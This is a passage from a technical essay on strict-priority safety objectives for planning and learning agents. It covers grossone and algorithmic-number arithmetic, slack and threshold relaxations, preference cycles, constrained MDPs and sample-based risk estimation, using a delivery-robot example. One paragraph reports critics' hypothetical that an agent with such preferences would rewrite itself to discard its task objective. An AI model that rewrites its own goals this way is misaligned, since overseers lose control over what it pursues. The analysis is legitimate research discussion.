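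This is a good reason to care about the order, but a finite weight gets most of the order right. It can rank a more harmful policy above a less harmful one only if their harms differ by at most R/λ, whether or not the policies randomise. For the delivery robot at λ = 1,000, it correctly orders any two policies whose risks of injury differ by more than 0.9 percentage points.

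## Computing with grossone and algorithmic numbers

Adding a task reward of 1 to a penalty of 10¹⁷ doesn't change the total, because a floating-point number keeps only about 16 digits. A computer can avoid this by storing the infinite, finite and infinitesimal parts of each number separately. Yaroslav Sergeyev has built such a system on an infinite unit called grossone. Vieri Benci and Marco Cococcioni have built another, called algorithmic numbers, on nonstandard analysis, the theory behind the hyperreals.

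Sergeyev, Kvasov and Mukhametzhanov (2018), in *On strong homogeneity of a class of global optimization algorithms*, illustrate the problem with a function f whose lowest value, −12.03, occurs at three points. They compute 1 + 10⁻¹⁷f(x) in 64-bit arithmetic. The result is flat over many intervals, and the program wrongly reports a minimum at a fourth point. This sum has the same form as a finite safety value plus a tiny task reward. If ε replaces 10⁻¹⁷, the computer stores 1 and f(x) as separate coefficients, so adding 1 doesn't affect the precision of f.

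### Grossone and the Infinity Computer

Sergeyev introduced grossone, written ①, in 2003 as the number of elements in the set of natural numbers. He adds one axiom to those of the real numbers. De Cosmis and De Leone (2011), in *The use of Grossone in Mathematical Programming and Operations Research*, list its three parts:

- Infinity: every finite natural number is less than ①.
- Identity: ① obeys rules such as 0 × ① = 0, ① − ① = 0 and ①/① = 1.
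- Divisibility: taking every nth natural number, from any of the first n starting points, gives a set with ①/n elements. There are therefore ①/2 even numbers.

The powers of ① serve as the places of a numeral system, as the powers of ten do in decimal notation. Route A's score of 10 − 0.01ω has the coefficient −0.01 for the first power of ① and 10 for the zeroth. Ten units in one decimal place carry over into the next, but nothing carries over between powers of ①, because no finite number of units adds up to ①.

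Sergeyev (2015), in *The Olympic Medals Ranks, lexicographic ordering and numerical infinities*, illustrates this with the unofficial medal table of the 2014 Winter Olympics. Belarus won 5 gold medals, no silver and 1 bronze, and ranked above Austria, which won 4, 8 and 5. Sergeyev wants a single score that reproduces this order for any number of medals. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 for gold, silver and bronze fail, because two golds score 200, while one gold and eleven silvers score 210. Every other finite base also fails if a country wins enough silvers. With ① as the base, the two scores are 2①² and ①² + 11①. Their difference is ①(① − 11), which is positive because ① is infinite, so two golds rank higher.

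Ordinary numbers can also produce this order if the formula isn't a weighted sum. Let f(x) = x/(x + 1), and give a country with g golds, s silvers and b bronzes a score of g + f(s + f(b)). The second term is always below 1, so no number of silvers can make up for a gold. Belarus then scores 5.33 and Austria 4.90. But adding these scores together can give the wrong result. If a country wins one silver on each of two days, its daily scores add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as for one gold. A reinforcement learner adds up rewards and averages them over possible outcomes, so it needs scores that add correctly, as those in base ① do.

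The Infinity Computer is Sergeyev's patented design for a machine that stores and calculates with such numerals. In 2015 he described a working software prototype. *Non-Archimedean game theory* studied repeated games using a simulator written in Matlab, a standard program for numerical work.

### Truncated products and quotients

An algorithmic number is a finite sum of real multiples of rational powers of an infinite unit. Benci and colleagues call this unit α, but we will keep writing ω for it and ε for its reciprocal. They note two practical problems. Dividing one such number by another can give an endless series, as with 1/(1 + ω). If a program keeps every term, its numbers usually get longer and its calculations slower as it runs.

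Their solution is to keep a fixed number d of coefficients. In the simplest format, called bounded algorithmic numbers, the exponents are consecutive whole numbers, so the computer stores only the leading exponent and the coefficients, much as in scientific notation. With d = 3, it stores 2ω − 1 + 3ε as the exponent 1 and the coefficients 2, −1 and 3.

Suppose we multiply this number by 4 + 5ε − 2ε². The computer needs only the three leading coefficients of the product:

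- ω: 2 × 4 = 8
- 1: 2 × 5 + (−1) × 4 = 6
- ε: 2 × (−2) + (−1) × 5 + 3 × 4 = 3

The truncated product keeps 8ω + 6 + 3ε and drops the remaining terms, 17ε² − 6ε³. It takes six multiplications, whereas the full product takes nine. When each number has d terms, a truncated product takes d(d + 1)/2 multiplications and a sum takes at most d additions.

The delivery robot's break-even risk, 3/(4 + ω), is a quotient that long division expanded earlier into an endless series. With d = 3, the computer stops after three terms and stores 3ε − 12ε² + 48ε³. Multiplying this by 4 + ω gives 3 + 192ε³, which truncates to 3. Computing a quotient to d terms takes d divisions and d(d − 1)/2 multiplications.

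*Higher order numerical differentiation on the Infinity Computer* (2012) points out that such quotients distinguish Sergeyev's infinitesimals from dual numbers, a common tool for computing derivatives. Dual numbers also contain an element smaller than any positive real number, but it has no reciprocal, so they can't express an infinite penalty.

Solving an MDP rarely requires full products. If only the rewards contain ω, the algorithm multiplies values only by real numbers, and each of these products takes d real multiplications. With a safety level and a task level, that is twice as many as with a single real reward.

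### What truncation and rounding lose

With three coefficients, a number whose leading term is ω² can store only its ω², ω and 1 terms. Adding ε to ω² therefore gives ω², and subtracting ω² from the result gives 0 instead of ε.

Information also disappears when leading terms cancel. Subtracting 3ε from the quotient above leaves −12ε² + 48ε³. The result now has room for an ε⁴ term, whose coefficient should be −192, but the computer dropped that term earlier and stores 0 instead.

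Truncation can even make a solvable problem look impossible. Fiaschi and Cococcioni (2021), in *A Non-Archimedean Interior Point Method for Solving Lexicographic Multi-Objective Quadratic Programming Problems*, give a pair of equations that amount to

- (−1 + ε²)x + y = 1
- x + (−1 + ε²)y = 1

The solution is x = y = ω², although no number in the equations is infinite. With only two coefficients, −1 + ε² becomes −1, which leaves the equations y − x = 1 and x − y = 1, and these contradict each other. Fiaschi and Cococcioni recommend keeping some spare coefficients. They inverted a matrix whose entries ranged from multiples of ω to multiples of ε. Multiplying the matrix by its computed inverse gave errors of order ε² with three coefficients and ε⁴ with five.

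Keeping extra coefficients doesn't protect against rounding errors within a coefficient. Benci and colleagues inverted a 3 × 3 matrix with eigenvalues ω + 5 − 4ε, 1 and ε. The largest entry of the inverse should be about 0.966ω, but an ordinary inversion method gave −3.8 × 10¹⁷ − 1.5 × 10³⁵ε − …, which is finite and has the wrong sign. They attribute the failure to the matrix's condition number, which measures how much inversion can magnify errors and is infinite here.

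A single rounding error would produce these wrong numbers. If the eigenvalue ε were computed as ε − 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, its reciprocal would be −4 × 10¹⁷ − 1.6 × 10³⁵ε − … instead of ω. Any finite rounding error outweighs every infinitesimal. For the same reason, a rounding error in the safety values could override the task reward in policy iteration.

The acceptable error therefore depends on how the result will be used. Benci and colleagues also factorised a 5 × 5 matrix and multiplied the factors back together. The product differed from the original by 0.005 + 0.001ε², compared with a matrix norm of 6.24 + 3.88ε. They call this quite accurate, and it is for many purposes, but a finite error of 0.005 is infinitely larger than the infinitesimal part of the matrix, so it could reverse a comparison that depends on that part.

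### Linear programs with infinitesimal weights

Cococcioni and others have applied grossone to linear programs with ranked objectives. They give the first objective a weight of 1, the second ε, the third ε² and so on, and run the simplex method on the sum. At each corner of the permitted region, the method calculates how much the sum would change along each edge. If we are maximising and the change is 3ε − 7ε², the move leaves the first objective unchanged, improves the second and worsens the third. The change is positive, so the method may take that edge. The method handles all the levels at once instead of finishing one before starting the next.

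The published tests of this approach are small. Tellache, Meunier and Parmentier (2022), who are independent of the group that developed it, review them in *Linear Lexicographic Optimization and Preferential Bidding System*. The 2018 paper that introduced the method has four examples with at most ten objectives each. A 2020 extension to problems with whole-number variables has five examples, four with at most seven objectives and one with 200, which took about 32 hours on a desktop processor.

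Tellache and colleagues study a practical problem with many levels. Some airlines let pilots bid for flights and then build monthly schedules that satisfy the most senior pilot as far as possible, then the second most senior, and so on, so each pilot is a level. Finite weights quickly run out of precision. If scores go up to 100, the standard choice gives the first of ten pilots a weight of 100⁹ = 10¹⁸, which is already too large for 64-bit arithmetic to combine accurately with a weight of 1.

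Their own method uses vectors of ordinary numbers. It solves the linear program for the first pilot with a standard solver, then keeps only the variables that can change without lowering that pilot's score, and repeats this for the next pilot. This solves the version of the problem that allows fractional schedules, and further steps find whole ones. Most of the realistic Air France instances, with up to 100 pilots, took around an hour to solve exactly. The results show that a program can handle a hundred levels without grossone arithmetic, but not how much that arithmetic slows a program down, because the problem with 200 objectives was a different one.

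De Cosmis and De Leone use infinitesimals for a different purpose in the simplex method. When several constraints tie at a corner, the method can loop without improving the objective. A tiny change to the constraints breaks the ties, but it's hard to know how small a real-valued change must be. De Cosmis and De Leone use changes of order ε, ε² and so on, which are always small enough. The method then makes the same choices as an established lexicographic rule for breaking ties.

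### Interior-point methods and infinite penalties

With quadratic objectives, solving one level at a time has a disadvantage. After minimising the first objective, one has to add a constraint that keeps it at its minimum, and this constraint is itself quadratic. The second problem then needs a more complicated algorithm than the first. Fiaschi and Cococcioni avoid the extra constraint by adding the objectives with infinitesimal weights. One of their examples minimises

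x₁² + x₂² + ε(x₂ + x₃)

with each variable between 0 and 1. The finite part requires x₁ and x₂ to be 0, and the infinitesimal part then requires x₃ to be 0 as well.

They solve such problems with an interior-point method, which approaches the optimum through the interior of the permitted region instead of moving between corners. At each step, the algorithm solves a linear system to find which direction to move in and tracks a number μ that measures the remaining gap to the optimum. μ starts out finite and becomes infinitesimal once the first objective is within a chosen real tolerance of its optimum. The algorithm then starts to improve the second objective.

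In exact arithmetic, each direction also contains infinitesimal terms for the lower levels. Fiaschi and Cococcioni found that these terms cause numerical instability while the first objective is still improving, so their program deletes all but the leading term. In practice, the program therefore works through the levels in order, but in a single run and without adding constraints.

They prove that the number of iterations grows at most in proportion to d × n² × |log τ|, where n is the number of variables and τ is the tolerance. This is d times the bound for an ordinary quadratic program. Each iteration also takes more computation, because the linear system contains algorithmic numbers instead of real ones. The tolerance has to be a real number that applies to each coefficient separately, because an infinitesimal tolerance would make the bound infinite. They tested the method on four linear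 and quadratic problems.

De Cosmis and De Leone use an infinite weight to enforce a constraint. To minimise f(x) subject to h(x) = 0, they minimise f(x) + (①/2)h(x)² with no constraint. A finite weight usually lets the solution violate the constraint slightly, as when the delivery robot drove at a speed of 1/(2λ) instead of stopping, but an infinite weight makes the violation infinitesimal. De Cosmis and De Leone prove that, under some technical conditions, the finite part of the solution satisfies the constraint exactly and meets the usual first-order conditions for an optimum. The robot's best speed under an infinite penalty was ε/2, whose finite part is 0, as strict priority requires.

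### Games and Markov chains

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns T for defecting against a cooperator, R if both cooperate, P if both defect and S for cooperating against a defector, where T > R > P > S. *Numerical Asymptotic Results in Game Theory Using Sergeyev's Infinity Computing* (Fiaschi and Cococcioni, 2018) considers a tournament with three players who meet one another ω times. One always defects. The other two start by cooperating and stop when an opponent defects, but one of them resumes if the opponent cooperates again.

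If the payoffs are real numbers, the defector loses in a long enough tournament, because the other two earn R from each other in every round and R is greater than P. Fiaschi and Cococcioni let R exceed P by only an infinitesimal. With T = 10, R = 4 + 8.5ε, P = 4 and S = −1, the totals after ω rounds are

- 8ω + 12 for the defector
- 8ω + 3.5 for each of the others

The defector wins by 8.5 points. Ordinary numbers can give the same margin if R depends on the number of rounds, n. With R = 4 + 8.5/n, the totals are 8n + 12 and 8n + 3.5. The infinitesimal version allows the same R for every tournament length, and the defector also wins after any finite number of rounds.

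Another of Benci and colleagues' five-state Markov chains leaves the fifth state with probability ε at each step and enters it with finite probabilities from elsewhere. Their program computes the share of time the chain spends there as 1 − 9.769ε + 95.438ε², which agrees with the exact answer of 13/(13 + 127ε). The other four states have infinitesimal shares, but the program can still compare them, and the fourth state's share is 2.67 times the first's. A symbolic algebra program gives the exact fractions for this chain, but Benci and colleagues report that such programs have trouble with systems of as few as eight equations.

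Benci and colleagues compute eigenvalues iteratively, so they need a rule for when to stop. They stop when every coefficient changes by less than a real tolerance, which tests for coefficientwise convergence. For the matrix with eigenvalues ω + 5 − 4ε, 1 and ε, successive estimates of the largest are 0.224ω + 3.168 − 0.168ε, then ω + 5 − 13.157ε, then ω + 5 − 4ε. In a harder test with an 8 × 8 matrix, the program found the first two coefficients of ε + 2ε² + 9ε³ but stopped with 8.444 for the third.

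### Deep reinforcement learning

There is much less evidence about deep reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses neural networks to choose actions or estimate their values. The abstract of a talk by Fiaschi (2023), *Numerical Non-standard Calculus*, lists it as one of two engineering applications where researchers have already tested nonstandard arithmetic. The abstract cites a paper for the other application, quadratic programming, but gives no reference or result for deep reinforcement learning.

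In *Non-Standard Reinforcement Learning for Prioritized Multi-Objective Problems*, a 2024/2025 course project at the University of Pisa, Namaki and Settimelli also try the idea by training agents to land a simulated spacecraft. The agents' first priority is to avoid crashing, their second is to land upright and in the right place, and their third is to save fuel. Because this is coursework, it provides little evidence of how well such training works.

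A neural network's estimates usually contain errors far larger than rounding errors. If two actions are equally safe, the agent will almost always choose between them based on errors in their estimated safety, however precisely the computer stores the infinitesimal task reward.

### The dispute over grossone

Gutman, Kutateladze, Katz and others argue that grossone merely restates part of nonstandard analysis. Sergeyev (2018) quotes their construction and replies to it in *Independence of the grossone-based infinity methodology from non-standard analysis*. The critics take any infinite whole number ν among the hyperreals and let grossone be its factorial, ν! = 1 × 2 × 3 × … × ν. As Sergeyev accepts, this number is larger than every finite number, obeys the usual rules of arithmetic, and is divisible by every finite whole number because each is one of its factors.

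Sergeyev's main objection is that ν! isn't the number of natural numbers, which the critics also say. They reject the part of his definition that makes grossone the number of natural numbers, because the natural numbers have no greatest element. Sergeyev bases that part on an analogy with finite sets, in which the set {1, 2, …, n} has n elements and its last element is n. He also objects that an arbitrary ν has no definite value, so nonstandard analysis allows only symbolic work, whereas a computer can calculate numerically with grossone. He concludes that the two theories are independent but not in conflict. The critics also attack the medal example and propose their own way of ranking countries. Sergeyev replies that they have taken a playful note too seriously.

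Sergeyev is right that ν! leaves out counting, but nonstandard analysis can include it. Benci and colleagues define α as the number of natural numbers, using axioms that ordinary set theory can model. With further axioms, α is also divisible by every finite whole number k, and there are α/k multiples of k.

His claim that nonstandard analysis is purely symbolic has also become hard to defend. Fiaschi and Cococcioni repeated it in their 2018 paper on games, but their 2021 interior-point method calculates numerically with algorithmic numbers, which come from nonstandard analysis. Whether a calculation is numerical or symbolic depends on how the computer stores the numbers, not on which theory they come from.

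Most of this dispute does not affect numerical results. The truncated product 8ω + 6 + 3ε has the same coefficients whether ω stands for ①, α or ν!. The accuracy of this product, and of the optimisation results, depends on how many coefficients are kept and how they are rounded.

The choice of axioms can matter when a calculation has infinitely many steps. Suppose a player earns 1 in every odd round and nothing in every even one. After ω rounds, the total is ω/2 if ω is even and (ω + 1)/2 if it is odd, and the extra half point could decide a tournament. Sergeyev's axiom makes ① even, and ν! is even too, but Benci and colleagues' basic axioms don't determine whether α is even or odd. In a finite MDP with a discount factor below 1, the values come from finitely many linear equations, so the question of parity doesn't arise.

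## Near-ties in risk, slack and thresholds

Under strict priority, the task reward affects the robot's choice only when two actions are exactly equally safe. If every action carries a slightly different risk, the robot always chooses the safest one and the task reward has no effect.

### When the safety level decides everything

Suppose a delivery robot can take ten routes with task rewards of 1 to 10, and their risks of injury all lie between 0.0100% and 0.0101%, in an order unrelated to the rewards. If safety has strict priority, the robot takes the safest route, which could be any of the ten, so it earns 5.5 on average, the same as if it chose at random. Multiplying risk by an infinite number ω leads to the same choice, because even a difference in risk of 10⁻¹⁵ becomes infinite.

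Critics of lexicographic preferences conclude that lower levels would hardly ever matter outside toy examples. An action's expected harm is a sum over many uncertain consequences, so in a noisy world two actions will almost never tie exactly. The critics add that thinking about the lower levels takes computing power, so an agent with such preferences would want to rewrite itself to consider only the first level. This second argument can hold even if exact ties are common, because an agent that gives safety strict priority would give up its task level if the freed computing power reduced the risk of injury at all.

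Defenders of strict priority usually reply that exact ties do occur, because many actions have no causal path to harm. A robot in a locked depot can sort parcels by size or by address without changing anyone's risk of injury, so a model of the depot gives both actions the same safety value. Two actions can also tie because the designer has no evidence that either is more dangerous. Their expected harms are then equal, even if one would in fact have worse distant effects. Where there is no tie, defenders accept that safety should decide. If there is real reason to believe that sorting by size makes an injury more likely, they say, the robot should sort by address, and anyone who finds this absurd has put the harm on too high a priority level.

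But the task reward matters only if the tie is among the safest actions. The two ways of sorting carry the same risk, but the robot could also check again that the door is locked. If that lowers the risk by one in a trillion, the robot checks the door instead of sorting, and it keeps checking for as long as another check lowers the risk. So the reply works only where several useful actions reach the lowest possible risk, which is usually zero.

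A detailed model has few such floors. Sorting heavy parcels drains the battery, a flat battery delays the next trip, and a later trip may take place in the dark. A coarser model omits these effects, which restores the ties, but ignoring differences below a certain size already relaxes strict priority. A designer could also give remote effects infinitesimal probabilities, so that an infinite penalty becomes comparable with task reward. The designer must then decide which real risks to treat as infinitesimal, which is again a choice about how much risk to ignore.

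### Slack

Wray and colleagues consider a strict order too rigid because it doesn't allow a minimal risk for a large reduction in cost. They therefore add slack, an amount δ by which a policy may fall short of the best value at one level to improve the next. In their driving experiments, the car could add up to 10 seconds to its expected travel time when the driver was attentive, which let it favour roads where it could drive itself. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use lexicographic preferences with slack to limit harmful side effects that an agent's model leaves out. Their agent learns a penalty for these effects from feedback, and they report that the method worked in three test domains.

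Lexicographic value iteration (LVI) enforces slack through an allowance η, the tolerance it uses when deleting actions. An action's safety value is calculated as if the agent will be as safe as possible from the next step onwards. But the agent uses the allowance again on the next step, so the losses in safety accumulate.

To see by how much, let V be the best achievable safety value and let π be the policy that LVI returns. Every action π takes satisfies V(s) − Q(s, π(s)) ≤ η. The safety value of π itself, written V^π(s), contains the same immediate reward as Q(s, π(s)) and differs only in how it values the next state. The shortfall D(s) = V(s) − V^π(s) therefore satisfies

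D(s) ≤ η + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) D(s′)

If M is the largest shortfall in any state, then M ≤ η + γM, so M ≤ η/(1 − γ). This bound is the sum η + γη + γ²η + …, with one discounted allowance for each step.

The shortfall can be as large as this bound. Suppose a robot can stand still without risk or move crates at an expected harm of η, and either way it ends up in the same state. The allowance permits a harm of η at each step, so the robot moves crates forever. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the total discounted harm is 1, a hundred times the allowance.

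Wray and colleagues set the allowance per action to η = (1 − γ)δ, which keeps the total within δ. With a slack of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the allowance is 0.0001 per action. If the safety level is undiscounted, as in the model with a single unsafe outcome, the formula gives an allowance of zero. Any positive allowance can add up over an endless run. For example, a permitted risk of 0.1% per step gives a 63% chance of injury within a thousand steps.

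Such a small allowance keeps the robot from exceeding its slack, but also from using it well. Suppose a shortcut carries a one-time risk of 0.005 and earns a task reward of 1,000. A total slack of 0.01 covers this risk, but an allowance of 0.0001 per action rules the shortcut out. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein report that Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein identified this problem in 2015. Policies based on local allowances can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the total slack. In the example, the loss grows with the shortcut's reward.

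Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein instead apply the slack once, to the whole run:

1. Find the lowest expected harm H* that any policy can achieve from the starting state.
2. Find the policy with the highest expected task reward among those whose expected harm is at most H* + δ.
3. If there are more levels, turn each level's best value into a similar limit before moving on to the next.

Step 2 is a constrained MDP, an MDP with a limit on the expected total of some quantity. Linear programming can solve it with the dual program described earlier, whose unknowns x(s, a) are expected numbers of visits. The only addition is a constraint that the sum of harm times visits is at most H* + δ. But the linear program covers every state, so Miura and colleagues replace it with a search that starts from the initial state and skips many states that a good policy would never visit.

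### Thresholds

Gabor and colleagues relax the top level differently, by ignoring improvements beyond a set threshold. In their example, a hungry donkey stands halfway between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, someone may steal the other, so a donkey that cares most about preventing theft stays in the middle and starves. They give eating the first priority, but only up to the amount the donkey needs to stay alive. All policies that provide at least this amount tie, and the donkey chooses the one that loses the fewest plates. Gabor and colleagues point out that lower levels are useful only if several policies are optimal at the top level, and the threshold creates these ties.

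With a threshold of 1%, the delivery robot treats every risk below 1% as if it were 1%. Routes A, C and D then tie, and the robot takes A for its reward of 10. If A, C and D are closed and the only alternative to B has a 60% risk, the robot takes B, because both risks exceed the threshold and B's is lower.

Tercan (2022), in *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning*, applies this idea to a self-driving car. The car must first keep the risk of a crash below a threshold, then follow traffic rules, and only then consider its passengers' comfort. Tercan prefers thresholds to slack partly because slack small enough to keep LVI's guarantee is usually too small to express what users want.

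However, a threshold on the total risk doesn't fit the Bellman equation. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and the first step of a trip is equally likely to lead to a street with a 2% risk of injury or to one with no risk. The trip's total risk is 1%, which is within the threshold. But a Bellman equation that applies the threshold in every state treats the safe street as having a 1% risk, which raises the average to 1.5%, so the robot rejects an acceptable trip.

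Gabor and colleagues encounter the same difficulty with the donkey's food. Their recursive equation gives only a lower bound on the true value, capped at the threshold. Any policy that reaches the threshold according to the equation does reach it, but they warn that the approximation may lose optimal solutions. Later learning algorithms have the same problem. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) say in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods are heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to them, and that some fail to reach the goal.

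### A cycle of preferences

Slack also makes the robot's preferences less coherent. Consider three new routes and a slack of 0.01:

| Route | Risk of injury | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0.008 | 2 |
| G | 0.016 | 3 |

If the robot compares E, F and G in pairs, it prefers F to E, because the risks differ by only 0.008 and F earns more. It prefers G to F for the same reason. But G is 0.016 riskier than E, which exceeds the slack, so the robot prefers E to G. These preferences form a cycle, so they are not transitive. If the robot starts with E and gives up 0.1 of task reward for each swap it wants, it will go from E to F to G and back to E, losing 0.3 without any gain in safety. No utility can represent such preferences, whether its values are real numbers, vectors or elements of an ordered field, because every order on utilities is transitive.

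The algorithms described above avoid the cycle by comparing each option's risk with the lowest on the whole menu. When E is open, the lowest risk is 0, so E and F are within the slack, and the robot chooses F. When E is closed, the lowest risk is 0.008, so G comes within the slack, and the robot chooses G. Opening E therefore changes the robot's choice from G to F, even though the robot doesn't take E. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that an option chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it.

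Choosing from the whole menu also violates the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. Suppose only E and G are available, and a coin toss will decide whether the trip takes place. Before the toss, E has a risk of 0 and G has a risk of 0.008, so the robot plans to take G. If the trip then goes ahead, G's risk is 0.016 again, and the robot prefers E. Under strict priority it would choose E both times, because halving the difference in risk still leaves E safer.

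A fixed threshold avoids two of these three problems. With a threshold of 0.01, the robot ranks F first, E second and G third, whichever routes are open. But like a cap on risk, a threshold violates independence, because before the coin toss the robot would plan to take G, and afterwards it would change its mind.

### Constraints, penalties and priority on one map

The path-planning problem that Shakerinava and colleagues use to compare penalties, constraints and strict priority can also include slack and thresholds. Suppose three paths lead to the target, and let R be the distance travelled inside the unsafe region:

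- The straight path has length 10, with 4 inside the region.
- The corner path has length 11, with 1 inside.
- The outer path has length 13 and avoids the region.

The penalty approach minimises the path's length plus λR. The robot may choose its path at random, and the limits then apply to the expected distance inside the region.

| Approach | All paths open | Outer path closed |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with λ = 1 | corner | corner |
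| Constraint R ≤ 0.5 | corner or outer, with probability 1/2 each | no permitted choice |
| Threshold of 0.5 | corner or outer, with probability 1/2 each | corner |
| Slack of 0.5 | corner or outer, with probability 1/2 each | corner with probability 5/6, straight with probability 1/6 |
| Strict priority | outer | corner |

With all paths open, the constraint, the threshold and the slack produce the same behaviour. They differ when the outer path is closed, because the lowest possible risk is then 1. The constraint leaves the robot with no permitted path, the threshold makes it minimise risk, and the slack lets it exceed the new minimum by up to 0.5. According to Miura and colleagues, an advantage of slack over a fixed constraint is that a tight limit can't make the problem unsolvable.

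Without randomising, the robot could meet the constraint only by taking the outer path, which has a length of 13. Tossing a coin between the corner and outer paths uses up the whole limit and reduces the expected length to 12. Miura and colleagues give a simpler example, in which one path has a cost of 0 at the first level and 1 at the second, while the other has costs of 1 and 0. With a slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the second path with probability 0.3, which lowers the expected cost at the second level to 0.7. LVI never finds this policy because it considers only deterministic ones. Restricting the search to deterministic policies also makes the optimisation problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Linear programming can find the best randomised policy in polynomial time.

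The best policy under a constraint can also depend on where the run starts. Suppose every trip from a warehouse passes a junction, but only one in ten trips from a shop does. A shortcut at the junction has a 5% risk of injury, the alternative is slower but safe, and the constraint limits the risk to 1% per trip. A robot from the shop can always take the shortcut, because its risk for the whole trip is 0.5%. A robot from the warehouse can take it at most one time in five. Two robots at the same junction, facing the same risks, should therefore behave differently. Under strict priority, neither robot takes the shortcut, because the slower route is safe.

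Shakerinava and colleagues trace both differences to the fact that constrained MDPs violate independence. They cite a 2024 result that, in tree-shaped problems, a slightly weaker version of independence guarantees a policy that is optimal from every starting state and depends only on the current state.

Penalties avoid both complications because a weighted sum is an ordinary real-valued reward. However, a single set of weights can't reproduce priorities that change from state to state. Wray and colleagues prove this with a four-state example. The desired behaviour requires weights of exactly 1/3 on the first reward and 2/3 on the second in two of the states, and the reverse in the other two. The earlier result that a large enough λ gives the same optimal policies as strict priority still holds, because it assumes one fixed order for all states.

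### Is a relaxed priority still a priority?

Once we know the lowest achievable harm, adding the slack gives a fixed limit on harm. The robot maximises task reward within that limit, where task reward takes priority over safety. With a slack of 0.01, it accepts an extra 0.9% risk of injury for an additional 0.001 of task reward, because its objective doesn't penalise harm within the limit. A third level could minimise harm among policies with the same task reward, but it would rarely have any effect, because exact ties in task reward are as unusual as exact ties in risk.

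Slack also brings back an exchange rate between safety and task reward. On the map with all paths open, raising the limit by 0.1 shortens the expected path by 0.2, so each unit of distance inside the region saves 2 units of length. This matches λ = 2, where the penalty approach scores the corner and outer paths equally. The designer never chose this rate, and it changes with the map. If the outer path were 21 long instead of 13, the same limit would correspond to λ = 10.

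The designer still has to choose δ, but this may be easier than choosing λ because δ is an amount of harm, so choosing it doesn't require comparing injuries with deliveries. The designer does need to know how often the robot will act. Even a slack of one in a million per trip would allow a fleet that makes a million trips a day to cause an average of one extra injury a day.

These methods differ from an ordinary constraint when the limits can't all be met. A constrained MDP then has no solution, while a robot with a threshold reduces the most important harm as far as it can before considering anything else. In Tercan's example, a car has the right of way, but another driver fails to yield. The car can't both go first and avoid a crash, so it waits, because safety ranks above the traffic rules.

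## Learning strict priorities from samples

A planning algorithm is given every transition probability, so it can calculate whether two actions are equally safe. A learning agent has to estimate each action's risk from the outcomes of trying it. Strict priority depends on whether two risks are exactly equal, and often on whether they are zero, but no finite number of trials can establish either.

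### What a finite sample shows about risk

Suppose the delivery robot drives a route 10,000 times without injuring anyone. If the risk per trip were x, the chance of this happening would be (1 − x)^10,000. That chance is 5% when x is 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 0.0003, which is the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trips, so lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million trips without an injury, and no finite number of trips lowers it to zero.

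The estimate itself can still be zero. A route with a 0.01% risk of injury per trip has a 37% chance of causing no injuries in 10,000 trips. If none occur and the robot takes the observed rate as the true risk, it treats this route as if it were as safe as a riskless one and chooses between them by task reward.

At higher risks, the opposite error is more common. Suppose two routes each have exactly a 1% risk of injury per trip, and the robot drives each one 10,000 times. The chance that both routes cause the same number of injuries is only about 2.8%. If the counts differ, one route looks safer by luck, and under strict priority the robot takes it regardless of the task rewards. After a million trips on each route, the chance of equal counts drops to about 0.28%, even though the risk estimates are more accurate.

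A learner therefore needs a tolerance below which it ignores differences in estimated risk. Zhang and colleagues also use a tolerance in their planning algorithm, but the probabilities there are known, so the tolerance only has to cover small calculation errors. A learner's tolerance has to cover sampling error, which shrinks slowly as the number of samples grows. If one route has a 1% risk and another has a 1.01% risk, the robot needs about 7.6 million trips on each before the 95% margin of error is as small as the difference.

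The tolerance can shrink as the data accumulate. Suppose the robot has driven each route n times and ignores differences in estimated risk of up to √(ln n / n). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the chance of wrongly separating two equally safe routes is then at most 2/√n. Any real difference eventually exceeds the tolerance, so for a fixed set of routes the probability of a correct comparison tends to 1, even if nobody knows the smallest difference between them. But the robot can't tell when it has enough data, because for any n there are smaller differences that it would miss. After 10,000 trips per route the tolerance is still 0.03, and it takes about 2 billion trips to fall to 0.0001.

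### Regret bounds and infinite penalties

*Torture and Dust Specks and Joy Oh My*, a LessWrong post, proposes non-Archimedean utilities for harms of different severity. One commenter predicts that no coherent theory of agency with such utilities will ever exist, but would reconsider if shown a reasonable analysis of reinforcement learning for them. The commenter doesn't cite a theorem, but infinite rewards do break the regret bound, a standard guarantee of learning theory.

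Regret is how much less total reward a learner earns than the best policy would have earned. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a class of environments is learnable if one family of policies achieves low regret in all of them. A typical bound on total regret after T steps is proportional to R√T, where R is the range of the rewards, so the bound on average regret per step shrinks in proportion to R/√T. If R is the infinite number ω, this bound is still infinite after any finite number of steps.

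No algorithm can avoid this. Suppose one of two routes has a 1% risk of injury and the other has none, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Whatever rule it uses for its first trip, it takes the risky route with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of the two cases. Its regret in that case is at least 0.005ω, plus or minus a finite amount of task reward.

Learning theorists have a similar problem with traps, which are actions with irrevocable consequences. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which one first move leads to permanent heaven and the other to permanent hell, and the learner can't know in advance which is which. No policy has low regret in both cases, and the post calls the treatment of traps a big open question. Traps can occur with finite rewards too, but an infinite penalty makes every harm the agent can't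 rule out beforehand almost as bad as a trap, because no later task reward can make up for it.

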